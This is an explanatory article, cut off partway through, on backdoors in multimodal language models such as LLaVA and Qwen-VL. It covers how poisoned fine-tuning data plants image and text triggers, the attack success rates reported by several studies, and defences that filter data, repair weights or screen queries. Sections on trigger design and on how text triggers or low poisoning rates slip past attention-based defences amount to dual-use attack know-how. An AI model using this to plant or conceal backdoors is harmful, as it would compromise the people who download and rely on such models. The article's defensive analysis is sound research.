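# Removing backdoors from multimodal language models by repairing their internal representations

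## What is a backdoor in a multimodal language model?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, chosen by an attacker, that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. A multimodal language model takes images as input as well as text. LLaVA and Qwen-VL are two well-known open families, and research papers also call these models MLLMs, VLMs or LVLMs. An attacker can therefore hide the trigger in the image, the text, or both. Removing a backdoor means changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that the trigger stops working while ordinary answers stay about as good as before. The person doing the repair usually doesn't know the trigger, and often doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor at all.

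*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Qwen2-VL-7B, a model of about seven billion weights. When asked how many giraffes are visible in a photograph, the backdoored model correctly answers that there are two. If the question also contains the made-up word "BadMagic", the model still counts two giraffes but then appends the sentence "Bad model with backdoor injection." In another copy, trained towards a different goal, the same word produces a stock apology and no count. The appended sentence is a harmless placeholder for what a real attacker could insert, such as a false claim or a link.

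Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as an instruction the model has learned to follow when a particular phrase appears. The instruction is part of the same weights the model uses for ordinary tasks, such as counting giraffes, rather than separate malicious code. On nearly every input, it has no visible effect.

### From image to answer

Most multimodal language models join three networks. A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers describing what is in the picture. A projector (also called an adapter, connector or merger), which is usually much smaller, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes image and text as one sequence and generates the answer.

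Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position in the sequence. After passing through the projector, an image also occupies positions in the sequence, called visual tokens. The positions that carry words are called text tokens. Wei and colleagues count 576 visual tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, against a few dozen text tokens in a typical instruction. With a 40-token question, the image fills about 94% of the sequence. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the number of visual tokens depends on the image's resolution.

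The sequence passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per position and puts out a new one, mixing in information from other positions on the way. The vector for token $t$ after layer $l$ is that token's hidden state, $H_t^{(l)}$. From the hidden state at the end of the sequence, after the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. So the probability of an answer $y$ to an instruction $x$ about an image $I$ is a product over its tokens:

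$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

An image trigger, such as a patch in the corner of a photograph, changes some of the vision encoder's feature vectors and therefore some of the visual tokens the projector produces from them. For the trigger to work, the language model's layers must carry that change forward to the position where the model generates its next word. A trigger word enters as a text token, so it bypasses the vision encoder and the projector.

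### How training plants a backdoor

Most people fine-tune a pretrained multimodal language model rather than train one from scratch. They continue its training on a smaller set of examples, each with an image, an instruction and the wanted response, and this adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the parts that it trains. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses $W + BA$ instead of $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the two thin matrices have about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original, but this still leaves ample room for a backdoor. Wei and colleagues planted all their test backdoors by adapting the language model with LoRA while also training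 the projector.

Data poisoning turns fine-tuning against the model's eventual user. The attacker adds a small share of altered examples in which the input carries the trigger and the response is the attacker's. If $D_c$ is the clean part of the data and $D_b$ the altered part, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[L(f(x, I), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[L(f(x', I'), y^*)\big]$$

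where $f$ is the model, $L$ measures the gap between its output and the response in the example, $x'$ and $I'$ are the instruction and image with the trigger in at least one of them, and $y^*$ is the attacker's output. The clean examples hold ordinary behaviour in place and the altered ones tie the trigger to the target. An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset has to accept the ordinary loss for both parts, with $\lambda = 1$. One who runs the training can pick a different loss for each part, and some of the more careful attacks do that. Training isn't even strictly necessary, since Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons.

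### Triggers and objectives

The simplest image trigger is a patch, such as a small square of random noise somewhere in the picture. A blended trigger lays a second image faintly over the whole picture, like a watermark. A periodic trigger adds a regular wave of light and dark that a viewer can easily miss. Attackers can also warp the image slightly without adding anything to it. Text triggers are usually a rare word, as in the giraffe example, or a fixed sentence. Researchers often use "I watched this 3D movie", which looks less suspicious than a nonsense word because a person might write it.

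Combined triggers put one part in the image and one in the text. An attack can also work without any added signal. Wei and colleagues point to earlier attacks in which a particular kind of object in the scene sets off the behaviour. These attacks are awkward for a defender because the triggered input is an ordinary, unedited photograph.

Attackers' objectives also vary. The giraffe example shows two common ones, inserting text into an otherwise correct answer and making the model refuse. Older attacks on image-captioning systems replaced the whole output with a fixed text. Refusal is a special case of this, but it is less conspicuous because language models often refuse requests for legitimate reasons.

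*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark from Fudan University, Singapore Management University and the University of Melbourne, adds three more objectives. In a jailbreak, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests despite its safety training. In concept substitution, the model replaces one concept with another in fluent text; in the test case, it writes "banana" where the picture shows a car. In perceptual hijack, the model answers as if it were looking at an entirely different image, which in the benchmark is the Mona Lisa.

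### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's output. Careful studies also report how often the model gives that output without the trigger, which should be almost never if the backdoor is to stay hidden.

Clean utility is a model's performance on inputs without a trigger. For questions about images, the usual measure is visual question answering (VQA) accuracy, which compares the model's short answer with answers from several people. For captions, it is CIDEr, which scores the overlap in short word sequences between the model's caption and human ones, giving more credit for rare, informative phrases. CIDEr can exceed 100, and it depends on a caption's style as well as its quality.

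### How text and image triggers compare

*BackdoorVLM* runs twelve attacks against the five objectives on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers fine-tuned the language model and the projector on 20,000 clean examples and kept the vision encoder frozen. In the main experiment they added poisoned examples at a rate of about 1%, which comes to roughly 200. These are the attack success rates for the two objectives from the giraffe example, in per cent:

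| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, refusal | LLaVA-1.5, inserted text | Qwen2.5-VL, refusal | Qwen2.5-VL, inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Noise patch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Blended image | 97.3 | 93.5 | 64.3 | 29.9 |
| Periodic signal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Rare word and noise patch | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

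Two hundred poisoned examples are enough to make a word work as a trigger, but far too few for an image patch. The blended image does better than the patch, probably because it covers the whole picture. Image triggers need more examples than words do, but an attacker who builds the dataset can supply them, and even small image triggers then work well. When the researchers raised the poisoning rate to about 5% on LLaVA-1.5, the patch reached 99.0% for refusal and 98.3% for inserted text, and the periodic signal did about as well.

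How easily a model learns a backdoor also depends on the attacker's objective. Fixed strings are easy to teach, but concept substitution is harder. At 1% poisoning, the rare-word trigger achieved concept substitution 73.0% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 77.5% on Qwen2.5-VL, while the fixed-sentence trigger's success rate fell to 18.2% on Qwen2.5-VL.

The combined triggers presumably didn't work as their designers intended. The refusal backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 fired every time the word was present, with or without the patch, and never with the patch alone. The model had learned the word, which was the easier half of the trigger, and ignored the patch. The benchmark's general conclusion is that text tends to overwhelm the image when a trigger contains both.

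This tendency depends on how the attacker trains the model. In a further experiment, the researchers added examples that paired half of the trigger with a normal response, so that the backdoor would activate only when both halves were present. This hardly helped for the word and patch on LLaVA-1.5, where the word alone still worked 79.1% of the time. VL-Trojan, another attack in the benchmark, optimises both parts of its trigger and came close to needing both. Its success rate dropped to 9.3% with the text alone but stayed at 98.8% with the full trigger.

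Wei and colleagues found the opposite using the same kind of word and patch on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, again with refusal as the objective. The patch alone worked on 93.6% of inputs and the word alone on only 16.8%, whereas in the benchmark the word alone had worked on 99.8% and the patch alone on none. They trained the language model with LoRA and used a poisoning rate of 15%. This higher rate may explain the difference, since image triggers gain so much from extra examples, but nobody has isolated its effect. Whatever the cause, defenders can't assume that a model responds to the trigger the attacker designed.

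*BackdoorVLM* also trained different parts of LLaVA-1.5, using the patch at 5% poisoning. For refusal, training only the vision encoder gave 99.8%, training only the language model gave 99.6%, and LoRA on the language model together with the projector gave 99.5%. So a backdoor can end up in almost any component, and someone who receives the finished model can't assume it is in the language model.

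Ordinary testing would not have caught these backdoors. In the main experiment, VQA accuracy fell from 76.7 to about 75 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 83.1 to about 82 for Qwen2.5-VL. The starting figures are from the original models before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning itself, rather than the poisoned data, may have caused even this small drop.

### Attacks that keep the rest of the answer intact

The benchmark's main experiment covers attackers who only tamper with data. An attacker who controls the training can try to make the backdoor less noticeable. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) mainly attacks BLIP-2, an earlier multimodal model in which a trainable adapter connects the image encoder to the language model. The attack trains only the adapter and leaves both large networks unchanged. When an image contains a small pixel pattern, the model inserts the attacker's word, sentence or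 web address into its caption, and the rest of the caption still describes the picture.

The hard part was keeping the rest of the caption correct. With the ordinary training loss alone, the model sometimes ignored the picture, produced nonsense or repeated the attacker's text. TrojVLM adds a second loss that keeps each predicted word close in meaning to the right one. To evaluate captions for images containing the trigger, it deletes the inserted text and scores what remains. TrojVLM shows that the small connecting network is enough to hold a backdoor, even when the two large components are unchanged from a trusted developer's release.

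TrojVLM assumes that the attacker has access to all the training data. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents VLOOD, an attack that does not need this access. It starts from a trained model with no backdoor and uses 3,000 publicly available image-text pairs plus 3,000 poisoned copies of them, none from the model's original training data. On a captioning test, VLOOD reached an ASR of 99.9% with the trigger and 0.0% without it. CIDEr was 115.0 on clean images and 110.7 on triggered ones.

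In a comparison run, plain training on the same 6,000 examples also gave an attack success rate of 99.9% on triggered images, but the attacker's text then appeared on 62.7% of clean images as well, which any user would notice. The behaviour is easy to plant but harder to confine to the trigger. In another run, the researchers added only a loss that keeps the model's outputs on clean images close to those of the original healthy model. The attack success rate fell to zero on triggered images too, so the backdoor never took hold. Using this loss as a cure would require a healthy copy of the model to imitate, which people who suspect a backdoor often don't have.

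### What the defender has to work with

The options for dealing with a backdoor depend mostly on a person's or company's access to the training data and the model. A developer who controls the training data can search it for poisoned examples, remove them and retrain the model. A company that only passes users' queries to a model can screen or clean the inputs and monitor the outputs, but it can't change the weights, so the backdoor remains in the model and every copy of it.

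Someone who has downloaded a finished model stands between them. This person has all the weights and can inspect every hidden state, but never saw the training data. The defender in Wei and colleagues' work has a small clean set (100 trusted image-text examples in the experiments), but no clean reference model of the same architecture and no budget for full retraining. The defender also knows nothing about the trigger or the attacker's goal, and therefore has to apply the same repair to every model, including healthy ones, so a repair that noticeably damages healthy models would be of little use.

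Recent work on coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a user's computer, shows why this middle position deserves attention. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026), an account from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026), a technical paper on such attacks with three of the same authors, considers an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, publishes it with an attractive description and then gives up all control. The paper's backdoors reached success rates of up to 96.2%.

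Some of the poisoned models even beat the clean original on standard benchmarks, which gives people a reason to download them. Syros and colleagues add that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. Their experiments are on coding agents and don't involve images, so the 96.2% is not evidence about LLaVA or Qwen-VL. But backdoored multimodal models could reach victims the same way, because people download fine-tuned models from the same public hubs and know just as little about what went into them.

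## Can a backdoor be detected or blocked without repairing a finished model?

A backdoor can often be detected or blocked without repairing the model, at least when the trigger is in the image. A company that fine-tunes a model on other people's data can look for the poisoned examples and retrain without them. A company that already runs a backdoored model can check each query as it arrives and suppress the part of the image that activates the backdoor. Most of these methods are much less effective against text triggers.

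The provider of a fine-tuning service typically controls training, since a customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains a model on it. The provider has every poisoned example but doesn't know which ones are poisoned.

### Attention as a warning sign

Most of these defences use the model's attention. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. To compute the new vector for a position, a head gives that position and every earlier one a weight. The weights add up to one, and the larger a position's weight, the more it contributes to the result. The weights at the start of an answer therefore show which parts of the image and text contributed to it.

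A trigger in the image can reach the position where the answer begins only through attention, so it's reasonable to expect some trace of it in the attention weights. How clear that trace is depends on the trigger, the model and how the defender measures it.

### Finding the poisoned examples

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, present Believe Your Eyes (BYE), which searches for examples where attention collapses onto a small part of the image. The defender first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then runs it on every training example. For each layer $l$, BYE takes the attention from the first generated token to the visual tokens, averages it over the heads and computes its entropy:

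$$H^{(l)} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t^{(l)} \log A_t^{(l)}$$

Here $A_t^{(l)}$ is the share of the image attention that goes to visual token $t$, and $T$ is the number of visual tokens. Entropy is high when attention spreads widely and low when it concentrates. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, perfectly even attention gives an entropy of about 6.4, while attention split equally among four tokens gives about 1.4.

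Some layers separate poisoned from clean examples much better than others. BYE fits two bell curves to each layer's entropy values and keeps the layer only if the curves are far enough apart:

$$\frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} \geq 2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and spread of each curve. It then averages each example's entropy over the layers it kept, fits two curves again and discards the examples in the lower group. The defender retrains on what is left. None of this requires trusted examples or any knowledge of the trigger.

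Rong and colleagues tested BYE against a backdoor triggered by a black square in the centre of the image, with a poisoning rate of 10% and the fixed output "Backdoor Attack!". On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, BYE cut the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 97.3% to 0.05%, while accuracy on clean questions fell from 91.7% to 89.6%. On three other datasets, the attack success rate fell to 1.4% or less. For InternVL2.5-8B, a newer open model, the attack still succeeded on 6.9% to 12.4% of triggered inputs, and clean scores stayed within 1.4 points of the undefended model's.

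A filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned example to defend against a patch trigger. On a captioning dataset of 10,000 images, BYE caught 80.3% of the poisoned examples for LLaVA-1.5 and missed about 200, yet the attack success rate fell from 82.8% to 1.4%. A filter against text triggers would have to miss far fewer, since about 200 examples were plenty to plant a trigger word in *BackdoorVLM*.

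BYE's signal also suits only some image triggers. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) point out in *TCAP* that when a trigger is blended across the whole picture, the model can detect it without concentrating its attention on any one area. Their alternative, Tri-Component Attention Profiling (TCAP), measures how each attention head divides its attention between the system instructions, the image and the user's text. The system instructions include the developer's standing directions and the fixed markers that structure a conversation.

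In backdoored models, a few attention heads in the deeper layers divided their attention unusually when the trigger was present. Some gave more to the image and less to the system instructions, and others did the reverse. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the heads favoring the image pick up the trigger, while those favoring the instructions keep the output well formed.

TCAP tracks the share of attention that goes to the system instructions, because an attacker who poisons images or questions can't alter that text. For each attention head in the last eight layers, it fits between one and five bell curves to this share across the training set. It splits the curves into a small suspicious group and a large normal group, and keeps the ten heads for which the groups overlap least. Each of these heads then serves as an imperfect yes-or-no test of whether an example is poisoned. A standard statistical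 method for combining unreliable tests estimates each head's error rates and the probability that each example is poisoned. The defender removes every example with a probability above 50% and retrains.

Liu and colleagues compared the two filters on ScienceQA with 10% of the examples poisoned. The table gives each filter's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that were poisoned with the share of all poisoned examples that the filter caught. A perfect filter scores 100. The frequency trigger alters selected frequency components of the image, a change people barely notice.

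| Trigger | InternVL2.5: BYE | InternVL2.5: TCAP | LLaVA-NeXT: BYE | LLaVA-NeXT: TCAP | Qwen3-VL: BYE | Qwen3-VL: TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.9 | 100.0 | 6.7 | 99.9 | 25.1 | 96.4 |
| Blended image | 0.0 | 98.3 | 2.8 | 98.9 | 15.9 | 95.0 |
| Periodic signal | 9.9 | 92.1 | 7.7 | 89.7 | 9.8 | 86.8 |
| Warped image | 4.0 | 99.2 | 8.4 | 81.6 | 16.6 | 93.4 |
| Frequency change | 9.6 | 85.2 | 9.2 | 88.2 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

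BYE fails on every trigger that covers the whole image, and on two of the three models it also fails on patches. With the patch on Qwen3-VL, it flagged nearly all the poisoned examples, but also so many clean ones that it would have discarded over two-thirds of the dataset. With the blended image on LLaVA-NeXT, it removed clean examples and kept poisoned ones, and the retrained model's accuracy on clean questions fell to zero. Attention collapse seems to occur with some models and triggers rather than with backdoors in general.

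After TCAP's filtering, the blended trigger's success rate on ScienceQA fell from 93.6% to 0.2% for InternVL2.5 and from 96.0% to 0.1% for LLaVA-NeXT. The filtering was less effective for Qwen3-VL, where the rate fell from 86.2% to 15.6%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points for all three models. On four other datasets, the attack's success rate after filtering never exceeded 6.2%.

TCAP is sensitive to its settings. With six heads instead of ten, its F1 score for the periodic signal dropped from 89.7 to 1.4. The same settings worked on all three models, but a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned would have no easy way to tell if they failed on a fourth.

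### Correcting the data or changing the training

A defender can also keep the poisoned examples and correct their responses. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DiSP, which applies to diffusion language models. These models start with a response made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Their training makes them good at working with gaps, including gaps in the image. The diffusion model LLaDA-V kept about 90% of its score on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, when 45% of its visual tokens were masked.

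DiSP begins with a model trained on the poisoned data. For each training example, it scores every visual token by how much the model's first prediction depends on it:

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta e_i^\top J_i^\top F J_i\, \Delta e_i, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Here $p$ is the predicted distribution over next tokens, $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between visual token $i$'s vector and the mask's vector, and $J_i$ describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in the token's vector. The score approximates how much the prediction would change if a mask replaced the token. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so DiSP estimates it with random probes.

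DiSP then masks the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in LLaDA-V, and 50% in a second model, LaViDa, and has the backdoored model generate a new response. This response is usually normal because the trigger is hidden. DiSP pairs it with the original image, which still contains the trigger, and fine-tunes the backdoored model on the rewritten dataset, which now links the trigger to normal responses.

When the trigger was a small black patch, DiSP cut the success rate of a refusal backdoor in LLaDA-V from 98.5% to 1.0%. A text-insertion backdoor fell from 92.5% to 0.5%, and one that made the model describe dogs as boats fell from 94.5% to 0.5%. In LaViDa, the success rates of all three were 1.5% or below after DiSP. No MMMU score dropped by more than 0.4 points. In a further test on LLaDA-V, triggers that used noise patches, patches in all four corners or blended images were no more successful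 against DiSP. Masking the same number of tokens at random left at least 88% of attacks working, so the defense depends on which tokens DiSP masks.

Wan and colleagues also tried a filter that removed every poisoned example and nothing else. After retraining on the remaining data, LLaDA-V's refusal backdoor still worked 95.0% of the time. The retraining must have started from the backdoored model, because the backdoor worked 0% of the time in a model fine-tuned only on clean data. So even a perfect filter may do little unless the defender retrains from a checkpoint saved before the poisoning.

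Another possibility is to make the backdoor harder to learn in the first place, without identifying any poisoned examples. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, create a second view of each training image by masking, scrambling or replacing a random patch that covers 1% to 5% of it. They reason that the model's output for an ordinary image should vary slightly between the two views, while a triggered output stays almost identical. Training minimises

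$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{cv}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{ent}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss. $L_{\text{patch}}$ keeps the model's internal features for the two views close together, so that no small region matters too much. $L_{\text{cv}}$ is the similarity between the two sets of output probabilities, and minimising it pushes them apart. $L_{\text{ent}}$ discourages overconfident predictions.

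However, two good captions of nearly the same picture should also be similar. Fang and colleagues argue that the penalty falls mainly on triggered examples, where the similarity is more extreme. Their results suggest that it also affects ordinary examples, since the clean CIDEr score of the model OpenFlamingo fell from 98.9 to 89.4 on a standard captioning test.

The backdoors survived too, in weakened form. At 5% poisoning, six attacks had success rates of 96.7% to 98.9% without the defence and 27.1% to 58.6% with it, and results on two other models were similar. One of the six, which needs a trigger in both the image and the question, fell from 98.9% to 30.7%. An attacker who can try again would still find these backdoors useful. The method also roughly doubles the computation needed for training but adds none when the model is in use.

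### Suppressing the trigger in a query

An operator who can't retrain the model could try to clean each image before the model processes it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* that this works poorly. On a general question-answering dataset, a patch trigger still worked 80.5% of the time after ZIP, a method that reconstructs images with an image-generating model. ZIP reduced the success rate of an image-warping trigger to 7.0%, but blurring the images barely affected any of the attacks on that dataset.

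Evening out the attention that the output gave to the visual tokens was far more effective. It stopped the backdoor from working, even though every pixel of the trigger was still there. This is better evidence than the patterns BYE relies on, because it shows that the attack depends on the abnormal attention.

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues) uses attention to find the trigger and then deletes it from the model's input. For each layer, it averages attention over the heads and calculates how much each visual token receives from the positions after it. It then groups tokens with similar values and marks the group with the highest average. The marks from all layers together cover too much of the image, so PurMM keeps only those at or directly next to a position marked by a layer in the second half of the model, where triggers attract the most attention. It sets the vectors of the remaining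 marked tokens to zero and runs the model again.

PurMM does this for every query, so clean images lose some tokens as well. The tests used a black square and 10% poisoning. Clean scores are accuracy on ScienceQA and on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams, and CIDEr for captions:

| Model and task | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
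| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 99.6 | 0.8 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 84.4 | 4.0 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 83.0 | 5.4 | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 97.5 | 8.5 | 97.9 | 90.3 |
| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 93.1 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 93.9 |
| InternVL2.5, captions | 85.5 | 27.3 | 47.8 | 46.2 |

On LLaVA-1.5, PurMM blocks the attacker's answers and restores useful ones. Accuracy on triggered ScienceQA images rose from 0.4% to 83.9%, almost the same as on clean images. PurMM was less effective on InternVL2.5, where more than a quarter of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's answer on two of its three tasks.

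CleanSight, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, first decides whether a query is suspicious. For each head in three middle layers, it divides the attention that goes to the image by the attention that goes to the user's prompt. It then compares this list of ratios, $s$, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same ratios on 200 clean examples:

$$d(s) = \left\lVert \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

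If $d$ is above the 99th percentile for clean examples, CleanSight finds the visual tokens that receive more than 0.0001 of any head's attention and blocks them in all later layers. The 99th-percentile cutoff should produce a false alarm on roughly one clean query in a hundred.

Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with six image-trigger attacks on four datasets. Attacks that had succeeded at least 92% of the time succeeded at most 4.7% of the time with CleanSight. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL, the success rates of three of the attacks dropped to zero. Scores on clean inputs mostly stayed within a few points, but on a model with the VLOOD backdoor, CIDEr fell from 104.2 to 85.9 on one captioning set, and the score on one set of questions fell from 66.5 to 53.3.

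As with DiSP, it matters which tokens the defender removes. In a comparison run, deleting 90% of the visual tokens at random still left three attacks working about 99% of the time or more, evidently because a few surviving trigger tokens are enough to activate the backdoor.

PurMM and CleanSight both need access to the model's internal workings during each query, so a customer of a closed service couldn't use them. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues propose Trap on Text, which needs only the model's outputs and their probabilities. They observe that an image trigger makes the question almost irrelevant, so their method replaces every token of the question with a random one, keeps the image and runs the model a second time.

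Trap on Text compares a model's answers to a question and a scrambled version of it. A healthy model should answer the scrambled question differently and with less certainty. If the two answers share a phrase above a minimum length, Trap on Text treats the query as suspicious. It then compares the average entropy of their token probabilities and reports a backdoor if the difference is below a threshold. The researchers tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B and report large reductions in attack success with high clean accuracy. Unlike PurMM, which often recovers the right answer, Trap on Text only detects triggered queries so that the operator can refuse to answer them.

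### Triggers that escape

The idea that backdoors distort attention is fairly well supported for image triggers, provided the defender examines attention heads separately. BYE and PurMM average over heads, and both did worse on newer models than on LLaVA-1.5. When Liu and colleagues replaced TCAP's selected heads with an average over all heads in each layer, its F1 score for the blended trigger fell from 98.3 to 43.0 on InternVL2.5 and from 95.0 to 15.3 on Qwen3-VL. The reason may be that some heads shift towards the image while others shift away from it, so averaging partly cancels out the changes.

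Text triggers are a much bigger problem. BYE measures only how attention spreads over the image, and a trigger word doesn't change the image. PurMM and DiSP remove visual tokens, so the word would remain in the question. CleanSight might detect the attack, since its score also rises when the text receives unusually high attention, but it would then delete parts of the image and leave the trigger in place. Trap on Text would scramble the trigger word along with the rest of the question. The backdoor would then not activate on the second run, so the answers would differ and the query would be classified as clean. These predictions are based on how the methods work rather than on experiments, but they concern the attack that *BackdoorVLM* found easiest to plant.

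TCAP is the main exception, because a text trigger can also change how much attention the system instructions receive. When the trigger was the word "Hello!" at the start of the question, TCAP found every poisoned example on all three models with no false alarms, and the attack success rate fell to zero. A subtler trigger, a particular sentence structure instead of a fixed word, still worked 23.9% of the time on InternVL2.5 and 6.8% on LLaVA-NeXT after filtering, but never on Qwen3-VL.

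An attacker might still evade TCAP by poisoning fewer examples. TCAP relies on poisoned examples forming a visibly separate group, which is presumably harder to find when it is smaller. Liu and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% in most of their tests and never went below 5%, well above the rate a trigger word needs.

Some image triggers may also escape detection. If the trigger is an ordinary object in the scene, strong attention to it is hard to distinguish from the attention a healthy model gives any prominent object. An attack that leaves most of the answer intact also disturbs attention less, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is why TrojVLM was harder for CleanSight to stop than the other attacks.

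### The cost of checking every query

The paper that introduces OrthoPurify, a method for editing backdoors out of a model's weights, compares it with the two attention-based query defences, PurMM and CleanSight, on TrojVLM. The attack success rate was 50.0% with PurMM and 11.7% with CleanSight. In CleanSight's own tests, the rate for TrojVLM was between 0 and 4.7%, so its performance depends on the set-up. PurMM's poor result is less surprising, since its own experiments used backdoors that replace the whole answer.

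The same comparison covers computation. A repair takes more computation at the start but is done only once, whereas a query-time defence adds work to every request. Repair used less total computation than PurMM after 16 queries and less than CleanSight after 68, which implies that PurMM adds about four times as much work per query as CleanSight. Any public service would receive that many queries almost immediately. A query-time defence still makes sense as a stopgap, because an operator can switch it on without waiting for a repair or taking the model offline.

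However, it protects only the system it runs on, and every copy of the model still contains the backdoor. BYE, TCAP and DiSP can produce a model that is safe to share, but only if the defender has the poisoned training data.

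## Why do clean fine-tuning, pruning and quantization often leave the backdoor in place?

Someone with only the finished model and a few trusted examples can try four standard defenses: clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning, magnitude pruning and quantization. None of them targets the backdoor directly. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer clean inputs well, which a backdoored model already does. Pruning and quantization remove or round weights by simple rules that may have little to do with where the backdoor is. On multimodal models, these defenses have mostly either left the backdoor working or badly damaged the model.

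### What each remedy assumes

Clean fine-tuning continues the model's training on trusted examples with the ordinary loss. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for text-only models, describes the assumption that this will make the model forget the backdoor or overwrite it. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) gives this some theoretical support, proving that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, and that heavier poisoning takes more steps to undo. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl, so training on clean data moves the model toward that point wherever it starts. But a neural network's loss has many low points. At some of them, the model answers clean questions well and still has a backdoor, and clean training does little to move it away.

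Fine-pruning adds a pruning step before fine-tuning. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that are idle on ordinary inputs. The defender runs the network on clean examples, records each neuron's average output and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to drop. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores the lost accuracy.

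Fine-pruning was a clear improvement for the networks of the time. Fine-tuning alone removed a backdoor from a face recogniser, but it only cut the backdoor's success rate from 77.0% to 43.5% in a spoken-digit recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% in a traffic-sign detector. Fine-pruning cut those rates to 2.0% and 28.8%. All three networks were small classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, and the researchers pruned only one layer in each, which had 256 neurons in the digit recogniser. Finding the right neurons to delete is presumably much harder in a model with seven billion weights that can write any text.

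Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, regardless of their function. Engineers use it to shrink networks because the smallest weights usually matter least. Using it as a defence assumes that the backdoor depends on weights the model doesn't need for ordinary answers. *BackdoorLLM* tests a variant called Wanda, which also takes into account how active each weight's input is.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. With four bits per weight, each one can take only 16 values, multiplied by a scale it shares with neighbouring weights. Defenders hope that a backdoor depends on fine adjustments that rounding will destroy.

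### Why clean examples may not reach the backdoor

Liu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning fails when a backdoor uses idle neurons. If a neuron outputs zero for every clean input, its weights don't affect the clean loss. The gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, is then zero, so the neuron stays as the attacker left it.

This holds exactly for their networks, whose neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. The language models in LLaVA and Qwen-VL use smoother functions that are rarely exactly zero, but a looser version of the argument still applies. Take one layer with weight matrix $W$. A step of plain gradient descent on clean data changes it by

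$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i g_i x_i^\top$$

where $x_i$ is the vector entering the layer at clean position $i$, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there, and $\eta$ is the step size. If a trigger produces the vector $x'$ at the same layer, the layer's output for it changes by

$$\Delta W x' = -\eta \sum_i g_i \,(x_i^\top x')$$

This change is small if the model already answers the clean examples well, because the $g_i$ are then small. It is also small if $x'$ has little in common with any of the clean vectors. The second condition plausibly holds for text triggers in particular, because a made-up word like "BadMagic" will not appear in a set of 100 ordinary questions.

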